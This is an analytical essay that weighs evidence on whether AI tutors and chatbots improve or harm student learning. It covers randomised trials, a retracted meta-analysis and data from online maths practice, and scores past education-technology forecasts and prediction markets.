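Several randomised trials of AI tutoring found clear learning gains. The best known took place in a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Kestin, Miller and colleagues first described it in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), and a journal published the final version as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). The 194 students had two lessons in consecutive weeks, on surface tension and fluid flow. In the first week, half of them used a custom chatbot while the other half attended class, and the next week they swapped.

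The study compared the chatbot with a class where students worked on problems together and experienced instructors gave feedback, a method that usually beats lecturing. Kestin gave the chatbot the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for class, according to KQED. Students learned more from the chatbot in less time, with an effect of between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations on tests right after the lesson. Like Bloom's experiments, the study used a short course and a test closely matched to it, and such designs tend to produce large effects. It also had no comparison with human tutors, so it can't show that the chatbot equalled one. The researchers saw the chatbot as a good way to introduce new material before class (Harvard Gazette (2024)), and Kestin told KQED that he did not want it to replace professors.

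A World Bank team ran a longer trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. For six weeks, several hundred secondary pupils practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to a comparison group. The gain was about 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Because the comparison group had no extra lessons, some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and the teachers.

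*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) comes closest to testing Gates's claim because it compared an AI tutor with human tutors. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, ran the trial in five secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi's software randomly offered either a pre-written hint or a live chat. Each chat was also randomly assigned to a human tutor or LearnLM. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

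| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because pupils answered that question without help and on a new topic. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain and could plausibly range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The advantage over hints is much more certain. LearnLM was also reliable, as tutors approved about three-quarters of its 3,617 drafts with at most a trivial edit and later found only five factual errors. But the trial tested the model together with an expert who could overrule it, and the companies behind both products ran the trial. The new topic was also the next unit in the same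 sequence, which makes it a modest test of lasting learning.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. The students with AI did better on a test without it, and kept a smaller advantage after a week. The gains lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Part of that difference may be due to the students, since keener ones are more likely to ask for explanations. Such gains are not automatic. In a trial of maths practice in Turkey, pupils with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it.

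These results are encouraging, but the body of research is small. A February review, *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), found very few thorough studies of whether such systems improve learning. In September, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial comparing a science tutor called Medly with pupils' usual revision, still described the evidence from ordinary school conditions as comparatively sparse.

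### From a trial to a school

A tutor can work in all of these trials and still change little in schools, because researchers arrange for students to use it. In simplified form:

average effect = share of students who use the tutor × effect on those who do

If 15 per cent of students with access to a tutor use it, and it raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the Nigerian result, the average gain across all students with access is 0.045 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Even a tutor that raised its users' scores by two standard deviations would produce an average gain of only 0.3 at that rate of use.

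The Harvard students had a lesson to complete, and Eedi's software started a chat whenever a pupil made a mistake. Khanmigo, by contrast, originally waited for students to ask. To ask, students had to notice that they were stuck, work out why and put it into words, which is hardest for those who understand least. DiCerbo told Hess that many students in Khanmigo's chats answered "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK". One science teacher got better conversations after she and her class worked out useful ways to begin a question and she printed them on cards for their desks.

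Khan Academy faced this problem before it had a chatbot. Meyer cites a critique by Laurence Holt, who called it "The 5 Percent Problem" because the strongest results, such as a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in a 2022 study, left out the 95 per cent of students who had not used the exercises enough. According to Meyer, the effect shrank to almost nothing when a later study included many more of these students. The students who did practise may also have been more motivated from the start. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a pilot in pharmacy education, reports that heavier users of an AI tutor scored higher, but they too may have been more motivated. The difference between users and non-users was not statistically significant.

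Gates had described much of this in the talk that made him famous as an optimist. He said that AI would not immediately help with motivation, and that unlimited online practice had mostly served people like himself, while the children he had discouraged at school were not logging in at night "for more punishment". He also said that pilots mislead because a foundation picks talented teachers and tells them and their pupils that the project matters, but the improvement disappears when other teachers take over. Anyone who had heard the whole talk would have expected AI tutors to be capable and many students to ignore them.

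Mishra, in *Why Sal Khan’t*, thinks students had good reason to ignore Khanmigo. He says Khan learns a subject by reading, drawing, arguing with friends and making a video, which gives him a reason to persist through the hard parts, while Khanmigo gave students nothing to make and so no such reason. This fits the accounts from classrooms, but nobody has tested it against the simpler explanation that homework is dull and other chatbots give the answer.

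Human tutors supply some of what AI tutors lack. In the Eedi trial, 44 per cent of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another fifth changed the tone. A professional maths tutor who replied to Meyer's article estimated that only 20 per cent of the job was teaching maths, and the rest was building confidence and showing an interest in the student's life. If that is even half right, an unsupervised chatbot can explain maths as well as a tutor and still fail to keep the pupil engaged.

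Access has also become an obstacle again. The September 2026 moratoriums keep most pupils in New York and Los Angeles from using AI tutors at school, except in New York's small high-school pilots. Khan argues that bans hurt poorer children most, because richer families will find tutoring elsewhere. But the low use of Khanmigo suggests that giving poorer children accounts would not have closed the gap.

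### Capability, uptake and results

Gates's claim about capability amounts to saying that an AI tutor working alone does at least as well as trained human tutors, judged by the problems students later solve unaided. By the end of 2025 he was right about the direction, and the Eedi result suggests he may well be right about the size. But human tutors vetted every message in that trial, so it did not test an AI tutor working alone. The Harvard chatbot answered students directly, but that study compared it with a class rather than a personal tutor. A review of simulated surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, also put AI slightly ahead of experts, but it pooled only 268 participants and rated the certainty of its evidence as low. Gates set no deadline, so his prediction was not late. People who retold it added a deadline of October 2024, and that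 version was wrong.

His actual forecast for those 18 months held up well. Within that time, Khanmigo was giving feedback on essays and teachers were using chatbots to plan lessons. But AI help with maths was slower to reach the classroom. Riley showed in 2024 that Khanmigo could reject a correct step in simple algebra, whereas a year later LearnLM made almost no factual errors.

Khan was far too optimistic about uptake. Even if "every student on the planet" is read generously as most students in countries where schools have computers, Khanmigo reached about 15 per cent of those who already had access. His forecast looks better if any chatbot counts as a tutor. By December 2025 most British undergraduates had asked AI to explain a concept, so many students got something like a tutor, mostly without their university arranging it. But a chatbot that answers one question and has no record of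 what the student got wrong last week falls well short of the "amazing personal tutor" he described.

Results are the weakest part of the record. A transformation larger than any before it should be visible in the scores of whole school systems, and by the end of 2025 nobody had shown such a gain from AI tutoring. Khan's chief learning officer had not seen one by April 2026. Khan gave no deadline, so his forecast could still come true, but "at the cusp" implied a much faster change. Sharples's sentence is too vague to score, since it lists three possibilities after "could" and is almost impossible to contradict.

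Gates himself has become less sure of the benefits. In August 2026, *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) quoted him as writing that the tool that lets people learn more than ever "could also lead to many people learning less".

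## Did students stop thinking and learning for themselves?

Gates's worry that AI could lead to many people learning less had come up soon after ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Stokel-Walker that students who used the chatbot would be "outsourcing not only their writing, but also their thinking". She was concerned about the effect on human knowledge and ability, but did not consider this "an insurmountable challenge" and hoped that schools and universities would adapt. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought students might end up thinking more if teachers reworked their assignments in response to the chatbot.

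### What the fear and the hope predict

Wachter's remark about what students do while they work and her concern about what they can do afterwards need separate scores. A student who has a chatbot solve one tedious problem has outsourced some thinking but may not have lost any ability.

Wachter spoke of students in general, so the claim about behaviour is that by the end of 2025, more than half of students regularly had a chatbot do the reasoning in their coursework. The claim about ability is that by then, students did worse when working without AI than they would have if chatbots had never appeared.

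A reasonable threshold for the loss of ability is 0.1 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect on standardised tests was a gain of that size, so an equal loss would cancel out the gain from a typical school programme. The same threshold can apply to Narayanan's hope, which would be met if students whose teachers reworked their assignments did at least 0.1 standard deviations better on unaided work than students whose teachers did not.

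### Why doing better with a chatbot is not learning

The rise in grades in courses with a lot of AI-exposed homework can't show whether students learned more or less, because those grades may include work done by AI. If a pupil practises percentages with a chatbot and gets 18 of 20 questions right, the score doesn't show how many the pupil could have answered alone.

To measure learning, a researcher has to test pupils on a new task without the chatbot. The study also needs a comparison group, since most pupils improve with practice whatever tools they have. The researcher should assign the chatbot at random, because keen pupils might otherwise choose it more or less often than others. The test should come some time after the practice, because people forget and schools need learning that lasts. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had studied without AI answered 57 per cent of questions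 correctly straight after studying and 50 per cent a week later.

### The Turkish maths trial

In the best-known experiment, at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, nearly a thousand pupils received different kinds of help with maths practice (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*; final version published in a journal in 2025). About 50 classes in grades nine to eleven took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

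In each session, a teacher first explained a topic and worked through examples on the board. Pupils then solved practice problems with the help their group had received. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third had the same model, but the researchers had given it the correct solutions and hidden instructions, written with teachers, to give hints step by step and withhold the answer. All the pupils then sat an exam on very similar problems without textbooks, notes or chatbots. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

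| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score without help, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the textbook group's scores, not points on the exam. If the textbook group had averaged 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, pupils with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Those with the hints would have averaged 68 and 30.

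Judging from the chat logs, the plain chatbot did harm because most pupils asked it for the answer and copied what it wrote, although it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Pupils with the other version more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help with a step.

This is strong evidence that unrestricted access to a chatbot can reduce learning, because the type of help was assigned at random and pupils took the exam unaided. It is weaker evidence about why the hint version was safer because, unlike the plain one, that version both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Some pupils with the plain chatbot may have done badly because they had studied wrong answers. A later model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that would give pupils even more reason to copy from it.

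Pupils also took the exam after the practice in the same session, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasted. It covered one subject in one school, at a time when chatbots were new to most pupils. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

Pupils with the plain chatbot believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Those with the hint version thought they had done significantly better than they actually had. If this is typical, a student who is missing out on practice may not notice until an exam, and surveys that ask students whether AI helps them learn are poor evidence that it does.

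### When students use an ordinary chatbot to study

In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, students allowed to use AI did better on later tests without it, which seems to contradict the Turkish result. The 211 undergraduates, at Middlebury College in Vermont, had up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing or carbon capture and write an essay. About two-thirds of those allowed to use AI did so.

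On a test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who scored 56.3 per cent. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The later gap is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by luck about 7 times in 100 if AI made no difference. The first gap may be partly due to cheating, since students in the AI group admitted more often to breaking the rules of that test, though nobody broke them a week later. Excluding those who admitted it, the immediate gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

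Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs and grouped the students by how they had used AI. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining and helping | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
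| Doing the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage had gone. This fits Wachter's concern, but the group was only about six people (9 per cent of some 70 AI users), and they had chosen to use AI this way.

Experiments that steer students towards one use or another avoid self-selection. Contractor and Reyes found six of them, including the Turkish trial. In four, students steered towards getting help instead of answers did better on later tests, usually by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference. In one of these, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

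The trials' results therefore conflict less than they appear to from the headlines. Most of the Turkish pupils asked for answers, while most of the Middlebury students asked for explanations. The Middlebury students also had proctors in the room, a fixed amount of time and a prize draw that rewarded correct answers on the test. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes with a chatbot can spend the rest of the evening on something else. Contractor and Reyes accept this, and say their findings do not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

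The time pupils spend on homework seems to matter a great deal. In a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), those who used AI did worse in exams, but the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored just as well.

### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did more than any other study to spread the idea that chatbots stop people thinking. The 54 participants each wrote three short essays over several months, wearing caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked.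 They also struggled to quote from their own essays.

Eighteen participants switched conditions for a fourth essay. When people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of those who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues subtitled their paper "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt", which suggests that relying on a chatbot does lasting harm.

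Kosmyna herself was more careful. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she said that the study did not show stupidity or a "brain on vacation" and could not show what habitual use does in the long term. More connectivity can also be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, pointed out that the fourth essay was on a topic the participants had already written about, which may have taken less effort than a new one.

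In a comment on the MIT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues had performed as many as 1,000 statistical tests on the recordings without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. The MIT paper reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, and in another place it reports the opposite.

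Their most useful objection is that quoting a sentence from memory is different from understanding an argument. People can also hardly be expected to remember sentences they did not write. Search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as those who had no tools, so outside help alone did not harm recall. The study is reasonable evidence that people put less of themselves into an essay while ChatGPT is writing it, but very weak evidence that they think less well afterwards.

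### Large average gains, and a retraction

These studies caused alarm, but several meta-analyses reported that chatbots greatly improved learning. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, and these averages are again in standard deviations.

The most widely read meta-analysis, published in May 2025 by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, covered 51 studies. According to its abstract, which Human Progress reproduced, ChatGPT raised students' performance by 0.867 standard deviations and their "higher-order thinking" by 0.457. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* averaged 52 studies and found an even larger gain in achievement. Doo and Park (2026) reported a moderate gain across 22 publications in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT’s Influence on Learning Achievement*.

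| Analysis | Studies | Average gain | Where an average student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 52 | 1.19 | 88th percentile |
| Wang and Fan (since retracted) | 51 | 0.87 | 81st percentile |
| Contractor and Reyes, randomised trials with unaided tests | 14 | 0.19 | 58th percentile |

The averages at the top should have raised suspicion, since they are about nine and twelve times the median effect of 0.1 in education trials. In April 2026 the journal retracted the article by Wang and Fan (2026), in *Retraction Note*. Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* reported that discrepancies in the meta-analysis had undermined the editor's confidence in its validity and conclusions. By then, many people had read and cited it. The retraction removes what had looked like some of the best evidence that ChatGPT helps students think, but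 it doesn't show that ChatGPT harms learning.

A meta-analysis of 69 studies by Deng and colleagues found better performance, more motivation and less mental effort, according to the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*. Wachter had feared this drop in effort, though it sounds like a benefit. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, used the meta-analysis to show wider problems in the field. Studies often did not define clearly what students did with ChatGPT or what the comparison group did instead, and many measured outcomes with no clear link to lasting learning. A better result can't be credited to the chatbot if the class using it also got new activities and more attention. And when students keep the chatbot for the final task, even a large gain only measures assisted work.

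This criticism fits the finding in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* that gains did not depend on which version of the model students used, even though GPT-4 was much more capable than its predecessor. The paper's explanation is that classroom tasks rarely needed the stronger model. Another possible explanation is that something other than the chatbot produced much of the gain.

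*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) criticised ChatGPT comparisons on similar grounds. The National Education Policy Center described a wider review by František Bartoš and others that cast serious doubt on many more of the published meta-analyses.

Contractor and Reyes's average is more trustworthy because it includes only randomised experiments in which students took the tests without AI. It is still a respectable gain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.29. However, many of the 14 studies used chatbots that researchers had adapted for teaching, or teacher-guided sessions. The average therefore reflects what AI can do under favourable conditions, and is weak evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot to finish their homework.

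### What national test scores can show

National tests measure unaided work, because pupils sit them under supervision, but they can't isolate the effect of chatbots on students more widely. Chatbots reached the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. American scores had also begun to slip in the 2010s, and fell further during the pandemic. A 15-year-old who took a test in 2025 had lived through both school closures and the arrival of ChatGPT, and a low score could be due to either or both.

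The effect of chatbots on a national average could also be too small to see. Suppose the 10 per cent of American teenagers who told Pew that they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help had each lost 0.2 standard deviations, and nobody else was affected. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is two points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. National scores can't detect moderate harm to a minority like this, but they could detect a much larger loss. If half of all pupils had lost half a standard deviation, the average would drop by 25 points, though people might still disagree about the cause.

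### Evidence from millions of maths problems

A better approach is to compare work that a chatbot can easily do with work that it can't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) does this with records from ALEKS, an online maths programme used by more than four million students a year. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they solve by moving parts of a plot on the screen. Anything that affected all maths equally, such as school closures, should not change the difference between the two.

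The main data cover 3.2 million problems between 2015 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, by 27 per cent in under three years. It fell by 31 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school pupils, and hardly changed among 10- and 11-year-olds. Time spent on graph problems was stable.

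On a placement test that decides which maths course new university students may take, answers to word problems got faster only when nobody was supervising. Chatbots are by far the most likely explanation, since students who had become quicker at word problems would have sped up under supervision too.

To see whether students had also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at questions that the placement test repeats at random to check what students remember. In supervised sittings, the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25 per cent relative to graph problems by late 2025. If 60 per cent of answers had been right before, a drop of that size would leave about 53 per cent right. In unsupervised sittings, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

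This is the closest thing to evidence about a whole population, but the result on memory is much less certain than the result on time. The memory result is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The students whose practice times fell were different from those who took the placement test, and nobody observed which students used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

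Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why results fell under supervision and rose without it. But a general decline in reading could also have lowered supervised scores on word problems, which require more reading than graph problems, even if chatbots did no harm. In unsupervised sittings, students could have hidden that decline by using a chatbot during the test. The data on memory start only in 2020, so it is hard to tell a longer decline in reading from an effect that began with ChatGPT.

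Middlebury students learned more with AI in a trial that gave everyone the same 35 minutes, but ALEKS users responded to chatbots by spending less time studying. A chatbot can therefore help students learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less if they study less.

### What students think

Students themselves have mixed views. When Contractor and Reyes asked their students how AI affects learning at college, 69 per cent of those who named any effect named both a benefit and a harm. The most commonly named harm was that AI lets students skip the work, and the most commonly named benefit was that it explains things. More than half thought that the effect depends on how a student uses it, which is also the best reading of the trials.

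They were less accurate about the size of the benefit. Students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, when the actual effect was 3.9 points. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3 points. The Turkish pupils had misjudged their learning even after using a chatbot, perhaps because they were younger or because the plain chatbot had given them so many finished answers.

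### Outsourced thinking

By the end of 2025, many students were having chatbots do some of their thinking. The fall in time spent on word problems is hard to explain otherwise. Rismanchian and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course. In that study, 20 per cent relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment, and between 41 and 70 per cent did so at least once. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

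But no survey or study cited here shows that most students did this regularly. The figure in Pew's survey was 10 per cent. Some students surely understate their use, but a very large number would have to do so for the true figure to exceed half. Wachter was right about the direction of change but overstated its size. She gave no date, so her remark can't be judged on how fast the change came.

### Lost ability

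Good evidence supports her concern about ability for particular uses of AI. Pupils who practise maths by asking a chatbot for answers learn less than those who work without one, at least on the day. Students who have AI write an essay probably keep little of the advantage. Students who ask for explanations and put in the same time appear to make a modest gain.

No study has shown a loss or a gain of 0.1 standard deviations across a whole population. The ALEKS result suggests a loss, but only in one kind of maths problem and with wide uncertainty. The evidence from 2026, including the retraction and the record of falling study time, has weakened the optimistic case without proving the pessimistic one.

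It is too early to say whether Narayanan's hope came true. The trials in which researchers steered students away from ready-made answers suggest he may have been right about what better assignments could do. But in the 2026 survey, only about a quarter of American instructors were redesigning their assessments around AI, and nobody has tested whether their students think better unaided than students whose teachers changed nothing.

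This is the hardest prediction from those weeks to settle. Syllabi show whether courses still use essays and exams, but there is no similar record of how well a population can think. Almost all British undergraduates now use AI for assessed work, and the rest are unlikely to be typical, so few students could serve as a comparison group. Pupils who were 11 when ChatGPT came out will not leave school until about the end of the decade. The trials measured whether students could solve a familiar type of equation or remember how carbon capture works. Wachter's worry was broader and included whether people can still work out what they think about a question nobody has set them before, which no trial has tested.

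## Would history or prediction markets have forecast better?

People who knew nothing about chatbots could still have made forecasts in December 2022 by looking at what happened to earlier classroom technologies, checking the odds on a prediction market, or assuming that teaching would change little in three years. Researchers have compared experts with crude methods like these for decades, and the experts have often done no better.

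### Film, computer tutors and free online courses

In 1913 Thomas Edison told an interviewer that film could teach every branch of knowledge. He said books would "soon be obsolete" in public schools and the school system would be completely changed within ten years. Later writers merged these two predictions. Riley's article in Education Next, for example, says Edison predicted the end of books in schools within a decade, much as people attached Gates's 18 months to his bolder claim about AI tutors. Like Gates and Khan, Edison had an interest in the outcome. *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes his forecast partly to his large financial stake in the early film business.

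By 1921 Edison admitted that he had been "a bit ahead of the times" (*Moving Pictures and the Arts*, published 1948). He then gave textbooks another ten years as the main medium of teaching. About a decade after his first forecast, *Ten Years from Now* in The Educational Screen called it a "pompous absurdity", even though the magazine was devoted to film in education. Textbooks outlasted both deadlines. The historian Larry Cuban found in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that most teachers had used film only occasionally.

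Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, had more experience of teaching with his technology. In 1963 he set up a laboratory with IBM's help where primary pupils took maths courses on computers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*. In 1966 he predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have a tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". In a later essay, *Instructional Computers*, he still listed computers that talk and listen among future developments. Markoff (2014) called him prescient in *Patrick Suppes, Pioneer in Computerized Learning, Dies at 92*. He was, about the idea, but software that could hold such a conversation with millions of people arrived in 2022, 56 years after his prediction.

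The third wave of forecasts came in 2012, when universities and start-ups began offering free online courses open to anyone. Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist who had attracted about 160,000 people to an online Stanford course on artificial intelligence, told Wired that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Within two years he called his own company's courses "a lousy product". In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3 per cent of participants in Harvard and MIT's online courses completed a course in 2017–18.

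| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1913: film completely changes the school system | 1923 | Wrong |
| Edison, 1921: textbooks no longer the main medium | 1931 | Wrong |
| Suppes, 1966: an Aristotle for millions of pupils | "A few more years" | Wrong by decades |
| Thrun, 2012: ten institutions left | 2062 | Open, but thousands remain |

### The forecast for ChatGPT

All three cases suggest that enthusiasm would spread quickly and classrooms would change slowly. To turn this into a probability, a forecaster could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record so that a short run of failures does not produce a forecast of zero:

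probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Edison and Suppes are the two forecasters whose deadlines have passed, and both were wrong, so the rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. A 25 per cent forecast that chatbots would transform classroom teaching by the end of 2025 has a Brier score of 0.06. An enthusiast who had said 90 per cent would have scored 0.81.

Two cases are a tiny sample, but there is good reason to expect the pattern to continue. A school that adopts a new technology has to pay for it, train its teachers and rewrite its lessons, and several people can delay each step. *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) reported that a university committee wanted staff to be able to update courses without "multi-committee, year-long review processes". Those processes existed in 2022 too, so a forecaster could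 have allowed for them.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, teaching had changed about as slowly as this forecast implies. The University of Cambridge's *The revolution will not be generated*, from October 2024, found little evidence of real transformation and cited a RAND study in which only 18 per cent of American schoolteachers used AI in their work. But it cited a survey by Harvard undergraduates in which 90 per cent of students regularly used generative AI. Steve Watson, who studies AI in education at Cambridge, said his students used it in sophisticated ways while their professors were still at "kindergarten level".

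A forecaster relying on history would have expected those students to adopt chatbots only as fast as schools buy equipment, and would have missed the biggest change of the three years. Students could open ChatGPT on their own phones without asking anyone, whereas pupils in 1913 could not bring a film projector to school and nobody could take Suppes's computers home. By December 2025, almost all British undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work.

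Traders on the prediction site Manifold saw this problem early, in a market about American schools before 2030 titled *Will ChatBots become an indispensable tool for most children's K-12 grade education*. One trader noted that personal computers had probably taken 10 to 20 years to reach most schools. Another replied that computers had required schools to build labs and redesign lessons, while software could now run on equipment people already had. Both arguments were sound, but the first is a better guide to teaching and the second to what students do by themselves.

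The free online courses show that easy access is not enough. Huge numbers of people joined, but few finished because the courses required weeks of work. ChatGPT's most popular uses save students work. This difference may also explain why Khanmigo, which asks pupils questions, spread less than chatbots that answer them. A forecaster could have made this distinction in 2022, though its importance is much easier to see now that both results are known.

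### Betting on the admissions essay

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write. A "yes" share pays out in full if the event happens, so its price can serve as the traders' estimate of the probability. Someone who thinks the price is too low can buy shares, which pushes the price up.

The question closest to the forecasts about essays is Manifold's *Will technology related to ChatGPT significantly alter the role of Student Essays*, which concerns admission to the eight Ivy League universities in autumn 2026. In November 2024 the price was 71 per cent, from 17 traders. They had traded a total of 393 units of play money, less than half of the 1,000 the site offered new users. By May 2025 the question had 21 traders and the price was 60 per cent.

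For a "yes", at least one of three things had to happen:

- one Ivy League university omits the student essay;
- one of them adds technological requirements designed to prevent, detect or hinder the use of language models;
- three of them officially declare that the essay matters much less than before.

A high price on such a question can mislead a reader who sees only the title. If each of the eight universities had a 14 per cent chance of doing something that counted, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.86⁸, or 70 per cent. Traders could therefore have paid 71 even if they thought any given university was very unlikely to change its essay.

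Both prices date from before the admissions round in question, and no record of the result is available, so their Brier scores can only be calculated for each possible result.

| Price | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 71%, November 2024 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 60%, May 2025 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The policies that universities have described make "no" look more likely. Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* forbids applicants to use AI for anything beyond spelling and grammar, but relies on a signed statement. In *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*, Penn Admissions also asks applicants to certify their work, and suggests that they should be able to explain in an interview how they arrived at what they wrote. Neither policy mentions detection software, but a requirement to use it at any of the other six universities would have been enough for a "yes".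 If the answer was "no", both prices did worse than a flat forecast of 50 per cent.

### What the rules leave out

Several changes to admissions essays fall outside those three conditions because the universities that made them are not in the Ivy League. Zahra (2024) reported that Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical score in 2024 because it could no longer treat them as an accurate reflection of an applicant's writing ability. This is almost exactly the change described in the title. In autumn 2025, the California Institute of Technology introduced an AI tool to check the "authenticity" of applicants' research projects, and Virginia Tech introduced one that reads essays, according to Fortune (2025).

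Cornell came closer. In August 2026, The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026) reported that the university had dropped a 350-word question it had asked all applicants since 2024. The change came one admissions round too late. Even if it had come a year earlier, traders could have disputed whether removing one question counts as omitting "the student essay". The first condition also does not require AI to be the cause, so a university that abolished essays to save staff time would still have settled a question about ChatGPT.

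Manifold's *Will at least one Ivy-Plus college eliminate the personal statement* has tighter rules. It covers 13 universities, including Duke and Cornell, but counts only the main personal statement, so Cornell's decision does not qualify. In May 2026 its seven traders put the chance at 18 per cent for the 2026–27 round. The gap between 18 and 60 per cent is probably due more to the wording of the two questions than to any change of mind about essays.

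Every market has this problem to some degree. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a bet on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. The rules also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, could include being stuck in a lift during an important meeting.

Manifold's other question on student writing, *AI generated text will be permitted without restriction*, sets a very strict condition. It asks whether all ten of the top-ranked American universities will permit this before 2030. In July 2025 the price was 8 per cent, from 52 traders, and the same in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. The question's author had expected most people to bet on "yes" because he thought chatbots would soon be as ordinary as spellcheckers. In the comments, one trader asked whether all ten allowed even calculators without restriction,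 and another answered that some banned programmable ones in exams. A third pointed out that individual professors usually make such rules, so a single ban could decide the question. The author replied that he would go by what the universities seemed to tolerate.

If the answer is still "no" at the end of 2029, a forecast of 8 per cent will score 0.006, an excellent score on an easy question. Even if ten universities each had an independent 78 per cent chance of lifting all restrictions, the chance of all ten doing so would be only 8 per cent, so the price is weak evidence of how widely universities will accept AI.

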